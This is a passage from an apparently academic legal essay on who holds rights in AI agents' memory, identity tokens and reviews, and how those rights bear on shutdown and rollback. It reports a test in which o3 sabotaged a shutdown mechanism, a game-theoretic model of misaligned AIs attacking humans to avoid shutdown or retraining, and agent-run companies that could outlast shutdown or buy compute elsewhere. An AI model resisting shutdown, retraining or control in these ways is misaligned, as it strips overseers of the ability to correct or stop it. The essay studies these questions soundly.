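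Manipulation is also cheap, since the median cost of posting a review on Base was $0.0027. If an agent has *n* ratings averaging *m*, one new rating of (*n* + 1)*τ* − *nm* moves the average to any target *τ*. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, so one rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero. The standard includes a warning that readers should choose which reviewers they count. Careful readers would ignore such a rating, but others might not. The agent's owner could respond to a malicious review but could not remove it.

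### Tokens that carry memory

An ERC-8004 token does not contain the agent's memory. *Agentic ID*, a page by 0G, a company that develops a rival kind of token, says that the buyer of an ordinary agent token gets "a pointer to some metadata" and that the AI stays with its creator.

The Ethereum proposal *ERC-7857* is designed to make an agent's memory move with its token. The token records a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the agent's encrypted data, which can include its memory, model and character description. To sell the agent, the seller uses a trusted program to decrypt the data, encrypt it again with a new key, and encrypt that key so that only the buyer can decrypt it. A smart contract checks proof of these steps before transferring the token.

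The process shows that the buyer has received the data, but it cannot stop a seller who kept a readable copy from using it. The standard also has a separate function for cloning an agent's data into a new token. A holder can authorise someone to use the agent without seeing its data, but this requires a secure environment to run the agent, which the standard does not provide.

BNB Chain's *BAP-578* (2025), a draft standard for BNB Smart Chain, keeps detailed memory in outside storage and puts only a 32-byte hash on the blockchain. BNB Chain markets the resulting agents as "fully ownable, tradable" assets, but if the storage company deletes an agent's memory, nobody can rebuild it from the hash, which only lets someone check whether a file has changed.

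Another draft, *ERC-8217* (Makeig, 2026), ties an ERC-8004 identity to a second token, such as a collectible character. Whoever buys the character then controls the agent's identity. Nobody can change the pairing later, so a mistake would be permanent.

### What the token holder owns

A token meets the property tests in the previous section much more easily than the agent does. Its number and registry address define it exactly, anyone can see which wallet holds it, and a transfer to one person excludes everyone else. In *Osbourne v Persons Unknown* (2022), the English High Court accepted that unique tokens of this type are at least arguably property. Scotland's new statutory definition also seems to fit them, because it was written for assets recorded on systems of this kind.

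That property right would cover the token and little else. If a thief transferred the wholesaler's token, the wholesaler would have a good argument for getting it back. But owning the token would not give the wholesaler ownership of the memory files or any right to the provider's model. The registered holder may also not be the business that uses the agent. Xiong and colleagues found platforms that register identities in bulk. One account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 tokens and passed on all but 66, while a service called Olas kept 605 in a shared contract.

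The reviews are harder to classify. A buyer of a token with a good record would be paying mostly for the reviews, but the holder cannot edit them, delete them or stop anyone from reading them. In a case about sanctions, a US appeals court considered whether something that nobody controls can be property.

### *Van Loon* and records that nobody controls

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Users pay a fixed sum into a shared pool and receive a secret key that lets them later withdraw the same sum to an unconnected wallet. North Korean hackers laundered stolen money this way, and in August 2022 the US Treasury placed the contracts under sanctions. Six users sued. The main statute allowed the government to block "any property" in which a foreign country or national had an interest, so the government needed the contracts to count as property.

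The developers could originally change the pool contracts. In 2020 they gave up that power in a public procedure with more than 1,100 participants, leaving at least twenty contracts that nobody could alter or remove. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), Judge Willett, writing for the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, held that these contracts were not property under the statute. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024), the court reasoned that nobody could own the contracts or exclude others from using them. The Treasury's regulations defined property very broadly, but according to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the court noted that everything they listed was something a person could own.

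The ruling interprets one sanctions law and covers only contracts that nobody can change. The court suggested that Congress might update the law. Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC's Ability to Sanction Crypto Transactions* adds that the ruling largely preserves the powers of prosecutors, who had already charged Tornado Cash's developers.

No court seems to have applied this reasoning to an agent's reviews, but it would fit them fairly well. If nobody can own a permanent review, the wholesaler cannot claim it as property. Powers to freeze or take property would fail against the reviews for the same reason. A government could seize the identity token, because the token's holder controls it, but anyone could still read the reviews.

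Officials and courts would still have powers over people. A court could order a reviewer to mark a defamatory review as revoked, or order a marketplace to stop displaying it. The registries may also be easier to control than the Tornado Cash pools, because the code that ERC-8004's developers published for them is upgradeable. A court could order whoever holds the upgrade key to change how a registry reports its reviews. The original entries would remain in the ledger's history.

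### Stopping the agent and clearing its record

A provider can still stop an agent that runs on its servers. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, identifies computing as the clearest place to impose controls because today's AI systems cannot function without it. The provider can switch off the wholesaler's agent no matter who holds the token, and no smart contract can make the provider start it again. But a holder who had kept the memory files could run them with an openly available model on another company's machines, under the same token and with the same reviews.

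BAP-578 adds its own controls, which can pause or permanently disable an agent by blocking actions that pass through the token's smart contract. An agent that also had an email account or a supplier login could keep using them until someone revoked that access.

Clearing the record is much harder than stopping the agent. Suppose the wholesaler's rating were held in ERC-8004 instead of an ordinary marketplace. Rolling the agent back to month 8 would leave the reviews from months 9 to 14 in place, including any that depended on the false supplier record. If the agent were retrained, suppliers would still see the rating it earned with its old weights. If the provider deleted the agent for fraud, the token's holder could sell the token with its good reviews, and the buyer could link it to a new agent. An owner with bad reviews could register again under a new number.

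A provider that wanted to warn suppliers would need the holder's authorisation to edit the registration file. It could respond publicly to a review, since the registry allows anyone to do that. But each response attaches to a single review, so if each of the 2,300 orders had produced a review, the provider would have to post 2,300 responses to mark the whole record. Suppliers who looked only at the average would not see any of them.

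## Who would hold the interest

Whether a legal interest makes an agent easier or harder to shut down depends largely on whether the party that holds the interest can also stop the agent. If the provider owned the purchasing agent's memory, it could freely restore the copy from month 8. If the wholesaler owned the memory, the same rollback would destroy the wholesaler's property, and the provider would need a justification, such as a power in its contract.

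### The power to destroy

Lawyers have long counted the power to destroy a thing among its owner's rights. Lior Strahilevitz found in "The Right to Destroy" (Yale Law Journal, 2005) that American courts usually let living owners destroy their property but often refuse to carry out destructive instructions in a will. In *Eyerman v Mercantile Trust* (1975), a woman's will directed her executor to demolish her house in St Louis. A Missouri appeals court blocked the demolition because it would harm the neighbours and benefit nobody.

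According to Salib and Goldstein (2026), who cite Strahilevitz in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, an AI company may currently copy, restrict, modify or destroy a system it owns, and the legal system will help it against anyone who interferes. A provider may not need to own an agent's memory to have some of this power. The memory files are probably not property in English law, but a provider that controls the discs can erase them unless somebody else has a right that prevents it.

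The law occasionally lets someone other than the owner object to destruction. Under the US Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990, an artist can object when the owner of a work "of recognized stature" destroys it. A New York developer whitewashed the graffiti on a group of buildings called 5Pointz in 2013, and in 2020 a federal appeals court upheld an award of $6.75 million to the artists. They had earlier failed to get an injunction, so in practice only a liability rule protected them. The Act covers only certain kinds of visual art, but a legislature could use the same approach for agents and give users compensation for lost memory without making them owners of that memory.

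### What providers' terms leave to the customer

Major providers' terms separate ownership of content from control of the service. Under OpenAI's terms for individual users, effective December 2024, users keep their rights in what they submit, and OpenAI assigns them any rights it has in the output. OpenAI can suspend or close an account for a breach, for legal reasons, or because the account's use could cause risk or harm. It may also discontinue a service if it gives notice and refunds unused prepayments.

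Anthropic's mid-2025 commercial terms similarly gave business customers the rights to their inputs and outputs. Anthropic could suspend access if it reasonably believed its service was at risk or the customer was breaking the rules, and it could end the contract without cause on 30 days' notice. In its general terms of May 2024, Google disclaims ownership of original content that its services generate. It also promises reasonable notice and a chance to export content if it stops offering a service.

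These provisions deal with inputs, outputs and content, and an agent's memory does not fit neatly into those categories. Output normally means what the customer receives from the service, but a summary that the system writes for its own later use may never reach the customer. The wholesaler could argue that a note about a late delivery is output because the service generated it from the wholesaler's data. The provider could answer that the note is part of how its service works.

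Winning that argument might not achieve much. A provider that assigns whatever rights it has transfers nothing if it has none, and owning a text does not oblige another company to keep storing it. If the provider's terms resembled these, the wholesaler could own every word in the memory and still lose the only copy when the provider closed the account. Consumer law may limit such terms where the customer is an individual.

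### Deployers, employees, people in the records and investors

The customer under a business contract is the deployer, not the employee who works with the agent. If one of the wholesaler's buyers had spent 14 months correcting the agent's notes, that work would normally belong to the wholesaler, as a customer file would. If it belonged to the buyer instead, the wholesaler might have to ask a former employee before wiping a faulty agent. A person who runs an agent at home is both user and deployer, so this conflict does not arise.

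People described in the memory have a different interest. A supplier's sales manager may want the agent to forget a complaint about her, and data-protection law may help her. But most interaction records concern more than one person. *Beyond Provenance* (Chen, Qin and Lin, 2026) points out that no single person's consent can authorise the use of such a record, whether it concerns a conversation, a household or a clinical appointment. If everyone described in the wholesaler's memory had a veto, one person could demand that an entry be deleted while another insisted on keeping it.

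Investors usually have no direct claim. In *Macaura v Northern Assurance* (1925), the House of Lords held that a man who owned all the shares in a timber company could not claim on his own insurance for timber that belonged to the company. By the same reasoning, a shareholder in the provider or the wholesaler could not claim an agent's memory, but could press the directors to keep a profitable agent running. A lender with security over either company's assets would be in a stronger position.

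The table sets out how an interest in the agent's state would probably affect shutdown for each holder. The last column is an inference.

| Holder | What the holder can stop alone | Likely effect of the interest |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The hosted agent | Deletion becomes easier |
| Deployer | The agent's access to the deployer's accounts | Easier for the deployer, harder for the provider |
| Employee who uses the agent | At most their own sessions | Harder for both employer and provider |
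| Person described in the memory | Nothing | More pressure to delete particular entries |
| Investor | Nothing | More pressure to keep a profitable agent running |

### The case for giving memory to users

In *Memory as Asset*, an early draft, the computer scientists Pan, Huang and Yang (2026) argue that memory should belong to the person whose experience it records, a principle they call "Memory in Hand". They write that people on the early web kept control of the pages and posts in which they recorded what they knew, but that AI services then moved much of that knowledge into model weights and company databases. Memory services such as MemGPT, Mem0 and MemOS let an agent remember for longer but, according to the draft, leave control with the platform. The draft treats an agent's memory as an accumulation of the user's own knowledge because agents increasingly act for their users.

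This argument is about what people deserve and what would produce better AI, and "ownership" here mainly means control and portability. The argument is most appealing when the memory is personal. It fits the wholesaler less well because much of the memory in that case describes other businesses.

Pan and colleagues divide knowledge into a beneficial part, *K*⁺, and a harmful part, *K*⁻, and define a filter that lets only *K*⁺ influence the agent. The filter works only if somebody can tell the two apart. In the wholesaler's case, the false supplier record looked like ordinary knowledge for five months, and even after its discovery the provider and the wholesaler might disagree about which other entries it had tainted. If the wholesaler owned the memory, the provider would need a legal basis for overruling the wholesaler. The draft also proposes that users share memories in groups so that their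 agents can learn from one another. That would spread copies to machines the provider does not control, so deleting a memory from its own servers would no longer be enough.

### When two parties maintain the memory

Chen and colleagues reject both user ownership and platform ownership as the ideal. They start by observing that copying a memory costs almost nothing, while keeping it accurate takes continuing work. The user corrects mistakes and reports changed preferences, and the platform pays for the engineering that extracts, organises and retrieves the information. If either stops, the memory becomes outdated.

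Their economic model describes one person, one platform and a range of buyers who pay to use the memory. Improvements in the memory are given by

*Y* = *η*ₛ*e* + *η*ₚ*x* + *γex*,

where *e* is the user's effort, *x* is the platform's effort, and the two *η* terms measure how much each contributes. The last term allows the two kinds of effort to reinforce each other. Each party's costs rise with the square of its effort. Every use by a buyer also exposes the user to some harm, *λ*, because an accurate record of how someone makes decisions can help others to manipulate or imitate that person.

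Suppose a correction adds £100 of value, of which the user receives £40 and the platform £60. The user will not make the correction if it takes £50 worth of effort, although it would be worthwhile overall. The user would need to receive the full £100 to have the right incentive, and so would the platform. Since the shares cannot add up to more than £100, no division gives both the right incentive. An outside subsidy could solve the problem, as could a contract specifying each party's effort, but neither is available in the model.

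The model can also compare the two kinds of sole ownership. Let *k*ₛ and *k*ₚ stand for how productive the user's and the platform's efforts are relative to their costs. User ownership produces more total value when

*k*ₛ(1 − *λ*)⁴ > *k*ₚ(1 − 2*λ*).

If exposure causes no harm, the more productive party should own the memory. At *λ* = 0.2, user ownership is better only if the user is at least about 1.46 times as productive as the platform. At *λ* = 0.5 and above, user ownership is always better. When the two are about equally productive, dividing the continuing income between them is better than giving either one ownership.

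The comparison depends on the strong assumptions that records are authentic, everyone knows the relevant facts, and harm to the user has a price in money. The formula above also assumes that the user and the platform gain nothing from the memory except through sales to buyers. If the platform owns the memory, the user then gets only harm from it and stops correcting it. That is unrealistic for the wholesaler, which saves money whenever its agent remembers a supplier correctly and would keep correcting the notes even if the provider owned them. The prediction that sole ownership ends the other party's effort therefore does not hold, but the point about the £100 still holds because it does not depend on who the buyers are.

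Chen and colleagues tested the model on synthetic data from a simulated economy where they knew the true values. The model predicts that selling a memory more widely can eventually reduce the supply of good memory, because users respond to the added exposure by contributing less. Where the model predicted a noticeable change in supply, it got the direction right at 86.4% of the points, though in the worst group of simulations it did little better than chance, at 51%. In the simulation, a standard statistical estimate put the user's productivity relative to the platform's at about a quarter of its true value. Such tests can expose errors in the theory or the measurements, but they cannot show how real users behave.

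The model is about the upkeep of memory and hardly covers deletion, but it treats the right to income as separate from the right to decide how the memory is used. If the same separation were applied to shutdown, a law could give the wholesaler a continuing payment for improving the memory and leave the provider free to roll it back. The wholesaler would lose income from a rollback and might ask for compensation, but could not veto it.

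### Property and contract rights for agents

So far the holder has been a person or a company. Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, propose letting some future AI systems hold property, make contracts and bring tort claims (civil claims for wrongs such as theft or injury) for themselves. They argue for this on grounds of human safety and do not assume that the systems are conscious. Their proposal covers systems of roughly human-level ability, within wide margins, that pursue goals people did not intend. They exclude GPT-4 because its operator could switch it off instantly.

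Under present law, they argue, the owner of such a system has a strong reason to replace it. A system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth less than one whose goals overlap by 80%. The system, for its part, has reason to resist, since it cannot pursue its goals after shutdown or retraining. Governments would probably support the owner, so the system might see a threat in people far beyond the company. The two sides then face a game with these payoffs, the AI's first:

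| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI ignores humans | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Humans and the AI are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does. If humans attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have had 3,000 each if both had held back. Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects the worst that people can do to it.

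Salib and Goldstein find that a legal right not to be shut down, deleted or given new goals would not reliably keep the peace between AIs and humans. Suppose the right improves the AI's position when it obeys and humans exploit its work, so that the AI gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI now prefers obeying to fighting, and humans prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone, which is a kind of stable peace. It lasts only if the AI gets more than 1,000, since otherwise it would fight, and humans get more than 3,000, since otherwise they would leave the AI alone and it would attack. The two payoffs must therefore total more than 4,000. If they total 3,999 instead of 5,000, no version of the right can keep the peace.

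The AI also has reason to expect humans to repeal the right, because whatever it gives the AI comes at their expense. If humans expect the AI to grow stronger, they also have a reason to strike before that happens.

Contracts differ because both sides can gain from them. Without courts, a buyer does best by taking the goods and not paying, and a seller by taking the money and not delivering, so they do not trade. Once a court can award damages, both do better by keeping the contract. Salib and Goldstein accept that humans and AIs could not simply sign a peace treaty, since after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. They rely instead on many small bargains, such as computing time in exchange for work on a vaccine. In an invented example that ignores interest, an attack that yields 5,000 once is worth less than trade that yields 500 a year for more than ten years.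 The argument holds only if people still have something to sell that the AI wants.

The game is a coarse guide to shutdown because its human "attack" includes shutdown, retraining and total control. It therefore treats a pause that keeps all of an agent's state like a permanent deletion, on the grounds that a system disabled only temporarily could strike back later. But an example in the paper shows why the difference matters. A company forbidden to delete a model could give nearly all its computers to a successor, which would leave the old model intact but barely running. A ban on deletion would protect an agent's state while still allowing something close to a pause.

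The rights Salib and Goldstein favour would probably restrict shutdown too. They identify the obstacle to trade as an owner's present freedom to take whatever its AI earns, break any promise to it and threaten to delete it. An AI's contract would be worth little if the other party could escape it by having the AI deleted, so a law that made such contracts dependable would have to limit deletion in some way. This is an inference about the proposal's consequences, but it means that a law could reject a freestanding right against shutdown and still restrict shutdown.

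An agent with money could also pay to resist, by hiring lawyers to seek an injunction or renting computers from another provider. The paper argues that a system with valuable trade has more to lose from a fight. That gives it a reason to avoid violence, but a lawsuit would put none of its trade at risk. Someone who worries mainly about catastrophic conflict might accept slower shutdowns in return for a lower chance of war. That exchange would offer very little to a person whose concern is an agent that is merely faulty, as in the wholesaler's case.

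### Companies run by agents

Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company run by AIs and owned by identifiable humans. The company, not the AI, would be the legal person. It would hold property, make contracts and appear in court under its own name. Its owners would normally risk only what they had invested, as shareholders do now.

A secret digital key would control the company, and an AI manager would initially hold it. The manager could give other AIs limited permissions, such as permission to spend up to $100, and could later withdraw them. Any act done with a valid key or permission would legally count as the company's own, regardless of which model, or which copy of it, performed the act. A public registry would let a supplier check the company's identity and owners. No jurisdiction has created A-corps, but Arbel and colleagues cite as precedents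 Wyoming and Tennessee, which already recognise organisations that run partly through software.

The wholesaler could own an A-corp, a company that would hold the purchasing agent's contracts, money and trading record. If the provider shut down one instance of the agent, another could take over with the same assets and reputation, and suppliers would still be dealing with the same company.

Arbel and colleagues use this continuity to redefine shutdown. They cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of the model itself. Models that already resisted did so more when told that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again. A model's reaction therefore seems to depend partly on how it interprets shutdown. Under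 the proposal, shutdown would mean dissolving the company, not ending an instance. An AI that cared mainly about the company might then accept the loss of an instance. Arbel and colleagues concede that some instances may also value their own survival.

This could make it easier to pause or retrain a single instance, but the company would be harder to stop than the instance. Ending one process would leave the company with its money, its contracts and perhaps another AI that holds a valid key. The company could buy computing elsewhere, and sellers would find it an attractive customer because its legal status would let them sue it for an unpaid bill. Arbel and colleagues see this as a safeguard, because a copy that escaped without a company behind it would struggle to buy computing. That helps against an unregistered copy, but it also makes a pause by a single provider less effective against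 a registered one.

The human owners would keep a way to stop it. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that the owners could take the company's assets as dividends and wind it up. The owners might not want to do so while the company made a profit. A manager that opposed the decision could also spend money or sign long contracts before the owners regained the key, unless the rules let them cancel the key immediately.

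Critics may object that an AI which behaves well only until it is strong enough to turn on people could use an A-corp to get resources it could not easily gather otherwise. Arbel and colleagues reply that these resources would be visible, so courts could confiscate them and dissolve the company. Other A-corps that profited from a stable legal order would also have reason to help stop a rogue AI. This reply is more convincing for a state than for a private provider. A court can freeze a registered company's bank account more easily than it can find hidden cryptocurrency, but a provider that merely hosts one instance gains no such power.

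Arbel and colleagues expect badly run A-corps to run out of money and disappear, leaving those that guard their resources and pursue consistent goals. The same process would presumably also favour A-corps that avoid dissolution, including by lawful means such as keeping reserves for litigation, even if no AI wanted to survive.

### Agents without an owner

In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) considers an agent whose owner is no longer known. His example is an automated newsletter that gathers articles, sends them to subscribers and collects payments. If the record of its owner disappeared, it could keep running. Fagan worries mainly about tax. An ownerless service that paid no tax could undercut a taxed competitor, which would give owners a reason to hide or abandon their agents.

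If an agent can be traced to its creator, Fagan would apply accession, the doctrine that assigns a thing to the owner of something closely connected with it. For example, a calf belongs to the owner of the cow. He would also apply accession to an untraceable agent on a server that only one person or business uses. For an untraceable agent on a shared cloud service, he generally prefers first possession, under which whoever first gains decrypted access and takes custody would own the agent. If taking over an agent cost more than it was worth, a government or charity could offer a bounty.

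These rules would help with shutdown by giving somebody both the power to destroy the agent and responsibility for it. But the new owner would normally earn money by keeping it running, so for a harmful agent, a bounty for disabling it would be a better incentive than ownership of its profits. First possession could also encourage break-ins if people could not easily tell an ownerless agent from one whose owner had kept quiet. For example, a stranger might guess the password to the wholesaler's purchasing agent and claim ownership on the ground that the agent looked abandoned.

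### States that deny AI personhood

Some American states have passed laws against legal personhood for AI. Idaho barred granting personhood to artificial intelligence in 2022. North Dakota excluded AI from its statutory definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah prohibited its public bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would conflict with such laws, because an entity generally needs some form of legal personality to own property or sue in its own name.

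An A-corp is less clearly affected, because the legal person would be the company, and states have long treated companies as persons. Corporate law is a more immediate obstacle. Delaware, for example, requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons, as Arbel and colleagues note. As introduced in 2025, Ohio's House Bill 469 would bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as a company's directors, officers or managers. That would rule out an A-corp's defining feature, management by AI, even though people would own the company.

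Laws of this kind prevent an agent from having a claim that competes with its human owner's in a dispute over shutdown, but they don't affect disputes between two people or companies with claims to the same agent. In Utah, as elsewhere, the wholesaler could rely on its contract to oppose the rollback.

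## Contract, consumer and data-protection claims

Even with no property right, the wholesaler could have a claim against its provider, because contracts, consumer statutes and data-protection law create duties between particular parties regardless of who owns the files. If the provider had promised to keep daily backups for a year, losing six months of memory would breach that promise. An English court would normally award damages, which the contract may cap, and would consider an injunction only if damages were inadequate.

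Most cases will be harder, because providers' standard terms usually allow them to change or withdraw the service. The dispute is then about whether those terms are valid and what the provider must do before relying on them. Depending on the answer, a rule can forbid a shutdown or a change, delay it, make the provider pay for it, or even require it.

### When a provider changes a consumer's agent

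The main EU rules are in *Directive (EU) 2019/770 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), known as the Digital Content Directive. It protects consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession, who pay for a digital service. It also covers free services if the provider uses the consumer's personal data for more than running the service. The UK left the EU before the rules took effect and has its own consumer legislation. The wholesaler falls outside the directive, although member states may extend the rules to small businesses. A better test case is a woman in Lyon who pays €240 a year in advance for an agent that handles her travel and shopping.

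Article 19 covers changes beyond what is necessary to keep the service up to the required standard. The provider may make such a change only if the contract allows it and gives a valid reason, the consumer pays nothing extra, and the provider explains the change clearly. If the change would harm her use of the service more than slightly, the provider must also tell her reasonably in advance, in a form she can keep, such as an email. She can then end the contract free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later. She does not have this right if the provider lets her keep the unchanged version at no extra cost and that version still works properly.

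Replacing the agent's model would often meet these conditions. Under the Directive's preamble, "important operational reasons" are valid, and retiring a model that has become too expensive to run could be one. Harm is judged objectively, against what is normal for services of the same type. She would have a good argument if her saved procedure for booking trains stopped working, but probably not if she only preferred the old model's manner.

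The law treats a rollback differently depending on the reason for it. If the provider wants to save storage, Article 19 applies. But if a false record is making the agent pay the wrong company, the service is defective, and Article 14 entitles the consumer to have the defect corrected within a reasonable time. A rollback needed to correct the defect seems to fall outside Article 19, so the provider would not have to wait for a notice period to end.

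However, the repair must not cause her significant inconvenience. Losing six months of memory might, and she could then claim a lower price or end the contract. If an engineer could have removed only the false record, the rollback went further than necessary, and she could argue that Article 19 applied after all. These are inferences from the Directive's text. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the European Citizens' Initiative* (2026) noted in June that the EU's Court of Justice had not yet interpreted the Directive.

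If the provider ignores Article 19 and the service falls below the required standard, she can demand that the provider fix it, unless that is impossible or disproportionately expensive. If the provider has replaced the model, this comes close to a right to have the old one back. If it has destroyed the only copy of a memory, restoring it is impossible and she is left with a refund. If she ended the contract after nine months because of a harmful change, she would get back €60 for the remaining three. That refund does not compensate her for losing what the agent had learned about her, and any further compensation depends on national law.

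### Getting the contents out

Once she ends the contract on one of these grounds, Article 16 lets the provider close her account. If she asks, the provider must give her the content she provided or created, free of charge, within a reasonable time and in a common machine-readable format. The duty excludes personal data, which has its own rules. It also excludes content that is useless outside the service, that relates only to her activity on the service, or that the provider has combined with other data and cannot reasonably separate.

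A skill file that she wrote herself would usually qualify. A file that the agent wrote is less certain to qualify, because she may not have "created" it, and it may be useless elsewhere if it only works with the provider's tools. The right arises when the contract ends, so if the provider has deleted the file by then, there is nothing to retrieve. To be safe, she would have to end the contract as soon as she received notice of the change and ask for her files before the change took effect.

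The EU's Data Act, which was adopted in 2023 and has mostly applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud services, including businesses, a right to switch provider. The right covers software supplied over the internet, which probably includes a hosted agent. Customers can export inputs, outputs and metadata that their use of the service helped to generate, directly or indirectly. This is broad enough to cover most of an agent's notes, even those that nobody at the business wrote. The provider can withhold material protected by its own trade secrets or intellectual property.

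If the wholesaler were based in the EU, it would have to give at most two months' notice and would then normally have up to 30 days to move. The provider must keep the service running during the move, keep the data available for at least another 30 days, and then erase them. These switching rules apply when a customer decides to leave, and do not oblige a provider to keep an agent running because the customer wants to stay. They also do not guarantee that the exported notes will work as well with another provider's model.

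### Terms that allow deletion at will

A provider's contractual right to delete an agent depends on whether the term granting it is binding. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. The directive's list of potentially unfair terms includes one that lets a business end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice, "except where there are serious grounds for doing so". The Commission applied the same reasoning to online games in 2026, when it considered that a term might be unfair if it gave the provider a wide power to end the service without a clear justification or reasonable notice.

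Businesses have less protection than consumers, but in England the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 covers a business that deals on another party's written standard terms. The other party can rely on such a term to provide something substantially different from what the customer reasonably expected only if the term is reasonable. The wholesaler could argue that an agent without six months of its memory is substantially different. The provider would probably reply that a term letting it restore an earlier copy after a fault is reasonable, and it should win if the fault was dangerous.

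The Data Act similarly restricts terms about data that one business imposes on another. It presumes that a term is unfair if the term prevents the weaker party from obtaining a copy of data it provided or generated, or lets the stronger party end the contract at unreasonably short notice. Here too there is an exception for serious grounds. Such controls can remove a provider's power to delete an agent for convenience but still let the provider act in an emergency.

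### American claims over weaker subscriptions

Subscribers in the United States have begun to sue over AI services that they say got worse while they were paying for them. On 17 June 2026, two users of Perplexity, an AI search company, filed a proposed class action in a federal court in Northern California. According to the Daily Journal's *Perplexity sued over alleged cuts to premium AI subscription benefits* (2026), they allege that the company sharply cut access to its Deep Research feature on the $20-a-month Pro plan and sent users' queries to less capable models without adequate disclosure. Konnath (2026), in *Perplexity AI Limits Research Tool's Functions, Users Claim*, adds that the cuts allegedly came partway through fixed subscription terms.

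No court seems to have ruled on these allegations yet. The case may never proceed as a class action, because Perplexity's terms waive class actions and jury trials, according to ConductAtlas' *Class Action Waiver*. If a court enforced the waiver, each subscriber would have to bring a separate claim, which few people would do over a $20 plan.

A proposed class action against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes a related complaint about tighter usage limits and technical problems in March and April 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (2026). The technical problems weakened the reasoning of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and caused it to lose context and repeat tasks. Anthropic acknowledged the problems, reset the limits and later raised them.

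Both complaints allege that subscribers received less than they paid for, and neither appears to concern lost memory. Success would therefore make it more expensive to downgrade a model without warning. A provider could avoid much of that cost by announcing the change before people subscribed or renewed.

### Stop Killing Games

In April 2024 Ubisoft shut down *The Crew*, a racing game that could not run without the publisher's servers, and everyone who had bought it lost access. In the campaign that followed, Stop Killing Games, players asked for more than refunds. The campaign is probably the closest precedent for people seeking a legal limit on a company's power to disable software remotely.

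Its supporters used a European citizens' initiative, a procedure by which at least a million people can ask the European Commission to propose a law. They wanted publishers to leave games playable when support ended. Before disabling a game, a publisher would have to provide reasonable means for it to work without the publisher's involvement. The organisers did not seek ownership of the games or continued spending by publishers after support ended, and later stressed that they meant only future games. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced assessment for European Citizens' Initiative* reports a final count of 1,294,188 valid signatures, with the required minimum reached in 24 member states.

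The Commission refused on 16 June 2026 because it considered such an obligation disproportionate. It cited publishers' intellectual property and trade secrets, their freedom to end a business, the costs, and the security risks to players once a publisher stopped maintaining a game. It also pointed to existing consumer law, under which, for example, a player who paid in advance for a five-year contract can recover the price of the fifth year if the publisher ends the contract after four. If a contract has no fixed length, the refund depends on how long the player could reasonably have expected the game to last.

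Consumer organisations had told the Commission that players mainly wanted to keep their games, not to receive money. The campaign wanted something close to what Calabresi and Melamed called a property rule, under which a publisher could not simply pay to disable a game. The Commission offered what they called a liability rule.

EU policy could still change. In *Commission will engage with industry following European Citizens' Initiative* (2026), the Commission promised talks by the end of 2026 on a voluntary code of conduct for ending games, and a report on how the Digital Content Directive is working. Bailey reports in *EU rules against Stop Killing Games* (2026) that the campaign's founder still expects change. Rodriguez-Amat suggests in *Stop Killing Videogames* (2026) that the initiative could influence the Digital Fairness Act, a wider reform of consumer law. The Commission proposed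 that Act in November, and Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

California has gone further than the EU with a bill, AB 1921, that would require publishers to keep games usable for three years after the last sale or download. A publisher that then discontinued a game would have to offer an offline mode, community servers or something similar, unless security or legal reasons made this impossible. Rodriguez-Amat reports that a state Senate committee passed the bill on 29 June 2026.

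The campaign's demand would be riskier if lawmakers applied it to agents, because an abandoned agent can still send emails and place orders, whereas an abandoned game mostly affects its players. A duty to leave an agent working without its provider would also remove one of the parties best able to stop it. The Commission's objection about trade secrets would be stronger too, since a closed model's weights are usually among its provider's most valuable secrets. A duty to hand over memory and skill files, which the customer could use with another model, would address much of the campaign's concern at less risk.

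### Data protection as a reason to keep and copy

In *Oxford v Moss*, an English court held that the information in an exam paper was not property. But in *Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's exam answers, and the examiner's comments on them, were the candidate's personal data. Personal data are any information relating to an identifiable living person, so an agent's note that a supplier's sales manager is slow to reply would count, even if the note is wrong and nobody owns it.

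The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's retained version of it give people several rights over such data. Under Article 20, a person can obtain the data she has provided, in a machine-readable format, and take them to another service. This right covers only data processed by automated means on the basis of her consent or a contract with her. In their guidelines, European data-protection authorities interpret "provided" to include data that a service observes, such as a record of her purchases, but not what the service infers from them. The woman in Lyon could therefore take her messages and order history, but probably not the agent's conclusion that she prefers a cheap flight to a quick one.

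She could still see that conclusion by making an access request under Article 15, which covers inferences, but she could not require the provider to transfer it directly to a new agent. The Digital Content Directive would not help, since its retrieval right excludes personal data. These two portability rules are least suited to an agent's inferences about its user, which may be the most valuable part of its memory.

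Article 28 of the GDPR is less familiar but may matter more to a business customer. It requires a provider that handles personal data on the wholesaler's behalf to act only on the wholesaler's documented instructions. The GDPR treats erasure as a form of processing, so a provider that rolled back a memory full of suppliers' contact details without instructions might break the law. This rule would come closer than any other in this area to giving the wholesaler a veto over rollbacks, but it covers only the personal data in the memory. The provider could also avoid the problem by having the wholesaler authorise rollbacks when it signs the contract.

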